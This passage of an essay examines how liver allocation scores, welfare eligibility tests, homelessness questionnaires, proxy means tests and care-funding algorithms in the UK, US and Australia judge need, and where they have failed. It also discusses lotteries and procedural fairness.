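The transplant authority has defended the scheme by pointing to its overall results. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants did not worsen. They add that the authority investigates signs that some patients may be disadvantaged. Attia and colleagues also acknowledge that death rates on the list became equal across ages, so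 younger patients' losses were partly the loss of an earlier advantage over older patients.

Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and that the share has varied from 6% to 12% since. The totals also don't resolve the complaint about age, because deaths can fall overall while young people spend years too ill to work. Neither death rates nor the score measures that kind of harm. One patient who received a liver at 27 had planned suicide while waiting.

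The authority updated the score's estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It then commissioned a wider review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, welcomes the draft recommendations: a score based on need that includes quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, an appeals process, and a public tool for calculating scores. So after seven years of ranking patients by benefit, Britain's reviewers wanted to rank them by need again, using a broader definition of need. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, as a leader of its implementation. The policy in force from October 2025 still used the benefit score. PSC Support was wary of delay because some agreed changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for over five years.

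### Less than a second of life

NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the score to five decimal places. A hundred-thousandth of a day is less than a second, so a patient could in principle miss out on a liver because of a one-second difference in predicted life. If two patients have equal scores, the one with the lower registration number has priority.

Nobody can predict survival that precisely. Suppose each score has a typical error of 100 days, the errors are independent, and Grace scores 10 days more than Paul. If we know nothing else about them, the chance that she would benefit more is about 53%. Tossing a coin instead of choosing Grace would lose 5 days of life on average, half the gap between their scores. With a gap of 100 days, the chance that she would benefit more rises to about 76%, and the average loss from the toss rises to 50 days.

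The philosopher John Broome has argued that a lottery can be fairer than the ranking even when the ranking is accurate. He calls a reason for giving someone a good a claim if we owe the good to that person. Grace's illness gives her a claim to the liver. Being a brilliant teacher might be a reason to save her, but it wouldn't give her a claim. Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Doctors can't divide a liver between two adults in proportion to their claims, but they can divide the chances of receiving it that way. If Paul's claim is almost as strong as Grace's, giving her the liver outright leaves him with nothing, while a lottery gives him a chance close to hers. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so a doctor doesn't have to hold a lottery between a dying patient and someone with a mild complaint.

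When two patients' scores differ by less than their margin of error, the allocator has no good reason to give the loser for choosing the other patient. By drawing lots, it at least avoids claiming to have one. This defence of lotteries is more modest than the claim that even the loser benefits from having had a chance, but it may be stronger. It is fair to object that a patient with a failing liver is no better off for having entered a draw and lost.

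In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson applied Broome's argument to algorithms. They added that when many institutions keep choosing the same candidates, the institutions never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. A 2025 follow-up by Jain and colleagues examined whether using several equally accurate models, in the hope that they would select different people, could be an alternative to randomizing. In a healthcare example, the models produced only some of the equally good allocations, because all of them tended to rate certain qualified people as bad risks.

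Lotteries can also give unequal chances. In 2020 the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals planned one for remdesivir, a scarce COVID-19 drug. Essential workers and patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods would get 1.25 times the usual chance, and patients likely to die within a year would get half. If the usual chance was 40%, the first two groups would have a 50% chance and the third 20%. Britain's random choice between two liver lists is similar, but each group's share of new patients sets the odds. By September 2025, 491 of the 4,910 livers that had reached that stage in normal times had gone to the variant list. Patients on that list would rarely get a liver on predicted survival alone, and the draw guarantees them some without anyone having to convert symptoms such as itching into days of life.

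An allocator could keep its scores and draw lots among everyone within, say, 50 days of the top score. It should publish that margin in advance and record each draw, so that nobody can repeat a draw until a favourite wins. But a lottery corrects only for random error. The median score of the younger Edinburgh patients was 611 days below that of the older ones, so most of the younger patients would never have entered the draw, even if their scores were too low.

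## How welfare states assess need

A transplant service can estimate how ill a patient is from a blood sample, but no blood test shows whether someone can cope alone at home. Welfare agencies therefore ask questions, send assessors and search their own records. These methods often give different results for the same person, partly because they measure different things.

### Four senses of need

Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, found that British administrators and researchers used the word in four senses:

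| Sense | A person is in need if they... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | fall below a standard set by experts | Experts disagree, and may impose their own values |
| Felt | say they need the service when someone asks | Some don't know the service exists or hate to admit losing independence, while others exaggerate |
| Expressed | apply for the service | Many people in need never apply |
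| Comparative | resemble the people who already receive it | The current recipients may be the wrong people |

An application form captures expressed need, since only applicants fill one in. An interview can capture felt need, and normative need if the interviewer checks the answers against a standard. A database is best for identifying comparative need, because a program can search it for people whose records resemble those of past recipients. Such a search can find people who never applied, but only if they have left records.

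Bradshaw imagines a council that wants to know how many elderly people need public housing. The council can survey elderly people to count those in overcrowded homes and find out who would like to move. Its waiting list is easier to consult but much less reliable, because it includes people who have since found a home and may leave out homeowners and anyone who turned down a first offer. The council can also look for people who resemble its existing tenants. Bradshaw expects this to give nearly the same answer as the council's own standard, because the council used that standard to choose the tenants. A machine learning model trained on past awards has the same limitation, because it learns whom officials chose to help.

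Suppose one pensioner wants to leave an overcrowded home but has never applied to move, while another has applied from a home that is already adequate. A waiting list favours the pensioner who applied, but Bradshaw points out that the council could decide to put the one in the overcrowded home ahead. Many people in need may never apply. In Allegheny County, about two-thirds of the tenants who became homeless after an eviction filing had never asked for help.

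### Elsie's arthritis and Frank's roses

England uses a legal test to decide which adults qualify for social care. Until April 2015, according to the housing charity Shelter, each council chose how serious a need had to be. *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, which the government made under the Care Act 2014, replaced this with three conditions for the whole country. An adult has to meet all of them:

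1. The needs arise from, or relate to, a physical or mental impairment or illness.
2. Because of these needs, the adult cannot achieve two or more of ten listed outcomes.
3. This seriously harms the adult's well-being, or probably will.

The ten outcomes are eating properly, washing, using the toilet, dressing, using the home safely, keeping it habitable, maintaining relationships, taking part in work or education, using local services (including transport and recreation), and looking after a child. An adult counts as unable to achieve an outcome if they need help with it, or if they can manage alone only in significant pain or distress, at some danger to themselves or others, or much more slowly than normal.

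Elsie, an invented example, has arthritis. She can wash herself, but it hurts so much that she does it only once a week. Dressing takes her an hour. She has twice dropped a pan of boiling water, so she often skips dinner. Her needs come from an illness, she counts as unable to achieve at least three outcomes, and the effect on her well-being is significant, so the council normally has to meet her needs. An assessor who asked only whether she could wash, dress and cook might have recorded that she could do all three.

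Frank has milder arthritis. He washes, dresses and cooks without trouble, but he can no longer kneel to tend his roses, and he wants the council to pay for a gardener. His request also arises from an illness, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second because a house with an untidy garden is still habitable. Even if a generous assessor counted gardening as recreation, that would be only one outcome. Frank may be miserable about his roses, but that alone doesn't qualify him for help, much as caring a great deal about his monument didn't entitle Scanlon's man to help with it.

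The test handles these two cases well, but counting outcomes can produce odd results. Trafford Council's *Eligibility for adult social care* tells residents that all ten outcomes are equally important. Someone who can't eat without help but manages everything else fails the second condition, while someone who can neither volunteer nor get to the swimming pool meets it. Household A, with its comfortable home and failing lungs, had the same problem with the deprivation score. Councils may help people who fail the test, but they have no duty to. Unpaid carers have a separate test in which one outcome is enough, and recreation is listed as a separate outcome.

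The magazine Community Care reported that the government set the threshold at two outcomes after researchers tested three versions on 1,865 cases from 27 councils. The two-outcome version came closest to what councils were already doing. Choosing it avoided a sudden change in who received care, but as a result the national definition of need partly reflects what councils had been willing to pay for.

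### A questionnaire worth 17 points

The American government requires local homelessness services to assess everyone in a standard way and to put those in greatest need first. Many chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released in 2013. By 2015 it had spread to at least 39 states, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022).

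The second version of OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* for single adults (2015) has 27 questions and usually takes less than seven minutes. Interviewers need no special training. They ask mostly yes-or-no questions and rely on what people tell them.

| Part | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or over |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outdoors; a year of homelessness or four separate episodes |
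| Risks | 4 | Four contacts with emergency services or police in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky activities |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic self-care; homelessness that followed a broken relationship |
| Health | 6 | Physical illness; drink or drugs; mental illness; all three together; not taking medicine as prescribed; homelessness that followed abuse or trauma |

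The form recommends no housing help for people who score 0 to 3. A score of 4 to 7 leads to an assessment for rapid re-housing, which pays part of the rent for a limited time. A score of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support and no time limit.

Suppose Dennis is 62 and has slept outdoors for 14 months, which earns him three points on a housing assessment. He gets one more point each for his debts, his lack of daily activities, his bad lungs and having visited an emergency department four times, for a total of seven. If he also admits that drinking cost him his last flat, he scores eight and may get a permanent home instead of temporary help with rent. But he has reason to keep quiet. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) quotes a Minnesota assessor who recalled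 that staff used to advise people to hide their problems to get into a programme.

Unsurprisingly, scores are unstable. Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) summarises a study of the first version in a Midwestern county, where 89% of the people who took it twice got a different score the second time. Some people's circumstances had presumably changed, and many of the differences may have been small. But a one-point difference can decide what kind of housing someone is offered.

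The evidence on whether the scores predict anything is mixed. According to its abstract, the Midwestern study, which used records of 1,495 people, found that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services. *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) covered 16 communities and found that people with higher scores did return more often, whatever housing they had moved into. People who scored 8 or more but got only rapid re-housing returned three times as often as those who got permanent supportive housing. Nobody assigned the housing at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The questionnaire seems to be worse at detecting illness. In a North Carolina study that Petry and colleagues review, the answers of 197 chronically homeless adults only weakly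 matched established tests of trauma, health and substance use.

Wilkey and colleagues also compared scores by race around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke. Among single adults, 34.9% of white people and 31.0% of people of colour scored 8 or more, so people of colour were about 11% less likely to get a high score. In the model, white people's odds of a high score were 32% higher. Wilkey and colleagues misreport this as people of colour being 32% less likely to get one, and Petry and colleagues repeat the figure. Among families, race made no significant difference overall.

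White single adults were more likely to earn a point on eight of the 16 items studied, and people of colour on only three, one of which was sleeping outdoors. The wording of the items may explain some of this difference. For example, people can earn the medication point by not taking what a doctor prescribed, so those who haven't seen a doctor are less likely to earn it this way.

A gap in scores doesn't prove bias, because the groups might have different needs and the study had no independent measure of need. Cronley's 2020 study, as Petry and colleagues describe it, is more troubling because white women scored higher than Black women even though trauma or abuse was similarly common in both groups. OrgCode replied in its *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) that national data didn't support the claims of racial bias. It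 accepted that some communities had found harm to people of colour, whether from the tool, how staff used it, or wider racism.

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase the questionnaire out. It had meant the score to be a first step towards a fuller assessment, and complained that some communities relied on the score alone. Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) still gave staff in one Californian county instructions for administering it. The VI-SPDAT did ask everyone the same questions, and Moses and Oliva also warn against going back to complete discretion, under which a person's chance of housing could depend on their caseworker.

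### Estimating poverty from a roof

Many people in poorer countries work without payslips or tax records, so officials can't easily check their incomes. A proxy means test estimates how poor a household is from things an official can see, such as the roof. It works like this:

1. Survey a few thousand households in detail, recording both what they spend and what they own.
2. Use regression to find the formula that best predicts spending from the visible facts. The usual method chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
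3. Record only the visible facts for everyone else.
4. Put these into the formula, and help the households whose predicted spending is below a cut-off.

Suppose the survey produces this formula for daily spending per person:

$2.40 + $0.80 for a metal roof + $1.20 for a motorbike − $0.30 for each child

Real formulas often use dozens of facts and usually predict the logarithm of spending. With a cut-off and a poverty line of $2, four invented households come out as follows:

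| Household | Visible facts | Predicted spending | Real spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Two children | $1.80 | $1.50 | Rightly included |
| Hugo | Metal roof, two children | $2.60 | $1.40 | Wrongly excluded |
| Nadia | Three children | $1.50 | $2.80 | Wrongly included |
| Tomas | Metal roof, motorbike, one child | $4.10 | $4.00 | Rightly excluded |

Hugo has just lost his job, but the formula misses him because he still has the roof he bought when he was working. It selects Nadia, who isn't poor because her sister sends her money from abroad. The formula misses one of the two poor households, so the exclusion error is 50%. One of the two households it selects isn't poor, so the inclusion error is also 50%.

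More data would improve the weights but wouldn't solve Hugo's problem, because roofs change much more slowly than incomes. Regression also tends to overestimate what the very poorest spend. Its predictions leave out differences in spending that aren't reflected in the visible facts, so they vary less than real spending, and too few households get a very low prediction.

Errors in real programmes are large too. Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in 640 Indonesian communities. In some, the government used a proxy means test, which misclassified about 30% of households, leaving out roughly half of the poor and including nearly a fifth of everyone else. In others, residents met and ranked their neighbours from richest to poorest. They misclassified about 33%, judged by spending, but people were more satisfied with the results. That may be because residents knew about misfortunes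 like Hugo's, or because they had a different idea of poverty.

Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2018) tested several versions of the proxy means test on data from nine African countries. No version cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter, even with a budget that could have ended poverty if every payment had gone to the right household. Paying everyone the same amount did about as well. This is a strong argument against using proxy means tests to allocate cash, but it doesn't apply to goods like flats, which a government can't divide among everyone.

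Newer systems use proxies other than a household's roof. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used mobile phone records to choose who received emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) estimated that this produced 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than choosing recipients by where they lived, but 9% to 35% more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

### Just below the cut-off

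A cut-off treats nearly identical people very differently. If the programme pays $0.50 a day, a household that spends $1.99 can spend $2.49, overtaking a household that spends $2.01 and gets nothing. Dennis loses more than $0.50 a day by scoring 7, because a permanent home is worth far more than a few months' rent.

Because of measurement errors, some people who score just below the cut-off should have qualified. Suppose a short interview gives a third of people one point too few, a third one point too many, and the rest the right score. If permanent housing requires a score of 8, a third of the people whose correct score is 8 will miss out on it, and a third of those whose correct score is 7 will qualify.

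A programme that pays money can avoid the jump at the cut-off by reducing the payment gradually as spending rises. A housing programme can't give Dennis part of a flat, but it could give a fuller assessment to everyone within a point or two of the cut-off, where more information is most likely to change the decision. If the cases still look equally strong afterwards, the allocator could draw lots.

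Petry and colleagues note that some communities also seem to adjust their cut-offs when housing is scarce. A person can then stop qualifying even though their need hasn't changed, just as a household can lose its share of the battery when the stock falls from 30 kWh to 15.

### Who loses when the stock shrinks

Scarcity doesn't affect all groups equally. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two simple rules. One serves the highest category completely before it moves to the next, which is a form of strict priority. The other reserves a fixed share of places for each category. (They call this weighted prioritisation, but it doesn't weigh gains as weighted priority does.)

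Suppose a town's shelters hold 100 people in families and 100 single adults. Of the 200, 100 are newcomers and 100 are locals. Eighty of the newcomers are in families, but only 20 of the locals are. The town can house families first, or reserve 70% of places for them and pass on any they can't use:

| Places | Families first: newcomers / locals housed | Ratio | 70% for families: newcomers / locals housed | Ratio |
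|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% / 100% | 1 | 100% / 100% | 1 |
| 150 | 90% / 60% | 1.5 | 90% / 60% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 80% / 20% | 4 | 62% / 38% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 40% / 10% | 4 | 31% / 19% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8% / 2% | 4 | 6.2% / 3.8% | 1.6 |

Newcomers do better under both rules, even though neither mentions them. When families come first, the ratio rises as the number of places falls, until single adults get nothing. After that, the ratio stays at 4 while the difference falls from 60 percentage points to 6. An official who looked only at the difference could conclude that cutting another 90 places had made the system fairer.

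Moon and Guha found a milder version of this in shelter data from a large North American city. If there were enough housing for 5% of the shelter population and families were housed first, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get a home, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The difference is about one percentage point, but it gives refugee claimants a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the places for families would reduce that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for housing notice the ratio more than the difference. This is plausible, but their model can't test it.

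The fixed shares also have a drawback. In the invented town, 15 of the 50 places go to single adults, so 15 people in families miss out on homes they would have had under the other rule. If families really are in greater need, the gap between newcomers and locals may be acceptable. It is much harder to defend when the ranking comes from a questionnaire that underestimates one group's needs.

### People with thin records

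A group can also lose out because the allocator has less information about it. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies what happens when a few places go to the people a predictor rates most likely to benefit.

Suppose a council has 50 places to give out across two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in need. In the first neighbourhood, good medical records let the council identify 50 people who each have an 80% chance of being in need. The second has hardly any records, so everyone's estimated chance is 10%. These estimates are correct on average, but if the council picks the people with the highest estimates, all 50 places go to the first neighbourhood.

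A common fairness rule called equal opportunity requires the council to reach the same share of the people in need in each group. Because places in the second neighbourhood are so much less likely to reach someone in need, it has to get nearly all of them:

| Rule | Places in first / second neighbourhood | People in need reached, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 50 / 0 | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | About 6 / 44 | About 9 |
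| Proportional fairness | 25 / 25 | 22.5 |

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that there is no limit to how much of the benefit equal opportunity can lose. They prefer proportional fairness, which for two groups of equal size means maximizing the product of the two groups' benefits. With accurate estimates, it always keeps at least half of the benefit the council could have achieved by ignoring fairness. They also propose a milder version of equal opportunity, which compares the number of people reached in each group with the number the council could have reached by giving that group every place. In this example, it also splits the places evenly, and for two groups it keeps at least half of the benefit as well.

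Half is still a poor result, since 17.5 more people in need go without help than if the council had followed the highest estimates. The council would do better to learn more about the second neighbourhood. If interviews there identified 50 people who each had an 80% chance of being in need, it could give each neighbourhood 25 places and still reach 40 people in need.

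## Algorithms that misjudged need, and how their decisions were corrected

Records can be full and accurate but measure the wrong thing, which is much harder for a council to notice than thin records on one neighbourhood. In the best-known cases, the organisation running the system missed the fault, and researchers, lawyers or the people who had lost care had to prove it.

### Spending in place of illness

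American hospitals and insurers offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. Places are limited, so many use a commercial algorithm to pick the patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients for the extra help if their predicted costs were in the top 3%.

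The algorithm used predicted cost as a measure of need. This was understandable, since sick people usually cost more and insurers keep good records of spending. But it disadvantaged Black patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The difference arose because a Black patient's care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors. One person with diabetes and failing kidneys might see specialists regularly and have medical costs of $12,000 a year, while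 another with the same illnesses can't leave work and has costs of $7,000. An accurate prediction of cost would rank the first person higher, although the second may be in more danger.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses. Checking the predictions against real costs would not have exposed it. They could make the comparison because they had both the scores and the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients, which outsiders rarely get.

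The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% ranked highest when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the real algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

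The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Among patients with the same score, this reduced the excess illness in Black patients by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the company within days of publication, and a 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

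The number of illnesses is a better target than the number of dollars spent, but it is still a proxy for need. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so someone who never sees a doctor looks healthy by either measure.

### Arkansas and its 23 groups

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people on low incomes who might otherwise live in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a program used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups. The group largely determined the hours.

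The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, sorts people into categories. It first checks for expensive kinds of care, such as a ventilator, then for complex illness, then for problems with thinking or behaviour, and finally for physical limitations alone. Within these categories, it separates people by how much help they need with eating, using the toilet and getting out of bed.

The groups represented the care a person needed, but their designers had based them on the care similar people were already receiving. This is comparative need in Bradshaw's sense. When Magnus Björkgren, Brant Fries and Lisa Shugarman introduced the home-care version in 2000, the groups explained about a third of the variation in the cost of people's care. That may be accurate enough to divide a budget between districts, but an estimate for one person could still be far wrong.

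*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, 2018) describes how an algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition hadn't improved. Some people gained hours, but those who lost them couldn't find anyone to explain why. One assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing.

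Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the state and forced it to reveal how the program worked. During the case, Fries, who had helped design the method, found that a software vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The program also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, usually giving them too few hours. These were mistakes in carrying out the method, and correcting them would not have shown that the method itself gave people enough care.

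The courts didn't decide that either. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters had not explained the cuts properly. A state judge temporarily blocked the cuts for the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the state judge struck down the rule because officials had not properly notified the public that they were changing the method. In 2019 Arkansas switched to a system that adds up standard times for tasks such as bathing. Dobbs and the others won because of how the state had adopted its formula, so a state that announced the same formula properly might have kept it.

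### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. An assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, using up to 11 established questionnaires on topics such as mobility and memory, and the algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. These range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

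The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains the method. The algorithm first considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and then any complications that set them apart from people with similar abilities. The resulting level represents the cost of the support they need. But nobody works out that cost, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The algorithm assigns a funding level without first listing the services a person needs, so people may have to fit their care to the money.

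People with dementia seem most likely to get too little support. Vera, an invented example, can wash, dress and cook, but she leaves the gas on and gets lost on the way home. The Inspector-General warns that the algorithm can steer someone like her towards a low level of support because she is physically capable, before it accounts for her memory. England's eligibility test handles Vera's case better because it covers danger as well as physical ability.

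Assessors who saw such results could not correct them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' power to correct them. The department's instructions let assessors override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who thinks Vera needs level 4 must accept level 3 if the algorithm assigned it. The department said it would monitor how often assessors used the override.

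The argument for the algorithm is that people with similar characteristics and abilities should receive the same funding, whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument, but the algorithm is only as consistent as the answers it receives. Two assessors may judge Vera's memory differently, and an assessor who can't override the result may be tempted to change the answers, as the Minnesota staff did when they advised homeless people to hide their problems. A recorded override would at least let others see what the assessor had done.

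The department also points to the more than 22,000 assessments it used to build the algorithm, which it collected in a three-month trial in 2023. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because assessors use them only when there are signs of a problem. Very few people took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important they were. Taylor Fry assumed that the algorithm would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them, and its review excluded the question of whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. The consultancy also urged the department to validate the data further.

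Combining questionnaires compounds their error rates, as Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out. If each of 11 questionnaires were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57% of cases. Most assessments don't use all 11, and many errors would leave the funding level unchanged, so this doesn't mean that 43% of results are wrong. Nobody has published the actual error rate. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials said there was no consultation on the final algorithm and nobody had audited it.

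### How Australia has responded

Someone who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. About 800 people had formally asked for a review by late March 2026, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The minister for aged care counted roughly 250,000 assessments in the first half of the year (Aged Care Insite, 2026). The low number of requests could mean that most results are right, or that frail people seldom challenge officials. If 2% of those assessments had set funding too low, 5,000 people would have had grounds to complain.

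On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the human override, despite Labor's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised his own mechanism the same day. It would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had missed a person's needs. The Inspector-General considers this well short of letting a clinician decide, and wants assessors to have an override by the end of 2026.

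The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers are turned into results. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should follow in the first half of that year.

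The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. Outsiders have had difficulty testing them because the regulations set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations in the third. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm, since it was "not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was still unsure whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

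### Points for urgency

A separate algorithm decides how long people wait for the care. It adds up these points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs urgent access to home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Lives in a small rural town or remote area and has waited over six months | 1 |

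Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, and two or three make it medium. A new applicant who lives alone in a secure flat in Sydney, isn't Indigenous, and needs help immediately scores 4. However ill they are, they can't score 5 unless they have motor neurone disease. At the end of 2025, the algorithm had classed 129 of the 131,366 people waiting as urgent, about one in a thousand.

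People with motor neurone disease have automatically received all five points since June 2026. Scarr's *Senate Speech* had raised the case of a patient with the disease who was seeking more support. The change will help people who can't wait for support, but someone with another illness that progresses quickly still has to collect points for living alone or being homeless.

An urgent rating means care should start within a month. The Inspector-General observes that strict criteria for this rating therefore give the government longer to release places. Medium priority means an estimated wait of six to seven months. The median time from first application to the start of ongoing care was 347 days, and in that time Vera's needs could easily grow beyond those recorded in the assessment.

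### The planned tool for disability budgets

Australia intends to use another standard assessment, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), to set disability budgets. An assessor interviews the person and scores how often they need support and how intensive that support must be. The scores would then serve as a proxy for what the support costs. Nobody has lost funding under the new system yet, so there is still time to find its faults before they harm anyone.

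*I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that a submission to a Senate inquiry disputes the government's description of version 6 of I-CAN as the gold standard and questions the tool's scientific basis. Weisenberger concludes that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, which would affect 800,000 people.

"Validated" can mean several things here. Vivienne Riches and colleagues, who developed I-CAN, reported in 2009 that different assessors using an early version gave similar scores. They had less success using the scores to explain how many hours of support people received. An instrument can therefore describe needs reliably and still be a poor guide to what meeting them costs, which was also the weakness of the Arkansas groups.

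A standard assessment is probably easier to justify for disability support than for aged care. People have often had to support their claims with reports from their own doctors and therapists, so those who can pay for more reports can make a better case. Giving everyone the same interview would reduce that advantage. The government could test whether the interview also produces consistent and adequate budgets. Two assessors could separately interview the same few hundred people, while a panel that hadn't seen the scores worked out what support each person needed and what it would cost. If the budgets differed widely between assessors or fell below the panel's figures, the government would know before anyone lost care.

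### Four conditions for a fair refusal

People who accept that a budget is limited may still disagree about who should go without. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in 1997 that health insurers can't wait for agreement on principles, but can make their refusals legitimate by following a fair process. They called this accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

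1. **Publicity:** anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
2. **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources.
3. **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the institution meets the other conditions.

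The three systems already in use fell short in different places:

| | Spending algorithm | Arkansas | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Patients generally never saw their scores | Poor notice of the new method and of the reasons for cuts | Details of the algorithm came out 11 months after it started |
| Relevance | Past spending counted as illness | Coding errors left out relevant illnesses | Physical ability can outweigh dementia |
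| Appeal | Little a patient could do about a score | Hearings, but nobody could explain the result | Reconsideration, under fixed criteria |
| Enforcement | None until researchers got the data | Courts | An ombudsman, who can only recommend |

The right to appeal is less useful than it seems if the reviewer has to apply the same criteria as the original decision. In Australia, a reviewer can correct a form that wrongly records Vera as having a good memory. But if the form is right and the criteria give too little weight to memory, the reviewer can't assign a different level under the department's reading of the regulations.

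Critics, including the philosopher Alex Friedman, object that the relevance condition assumes an agreement that doesn't exist. Household E could insist that fair-minded people care about recreation. Daniels and Sabin leave such disputes to the process, so their conditions can't replace a decision about what counts as a need.

Some technical faults can also go undetected even when the conditions are met. Publishing the Arkansas formula would probably have exposed its mistakes quickly, since anyone with diabetes could have noticed that it left out their condition. But if the hospital had announced that it selected patients by predicted cost, many fair-minded people would have thought that sensible, and it took data to show that it wasn't. An institution should therefore also have to check its proxy regularly against a separate measure of need and publish the results for each group of applicants.

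### Does it help to let caseworkers decide?

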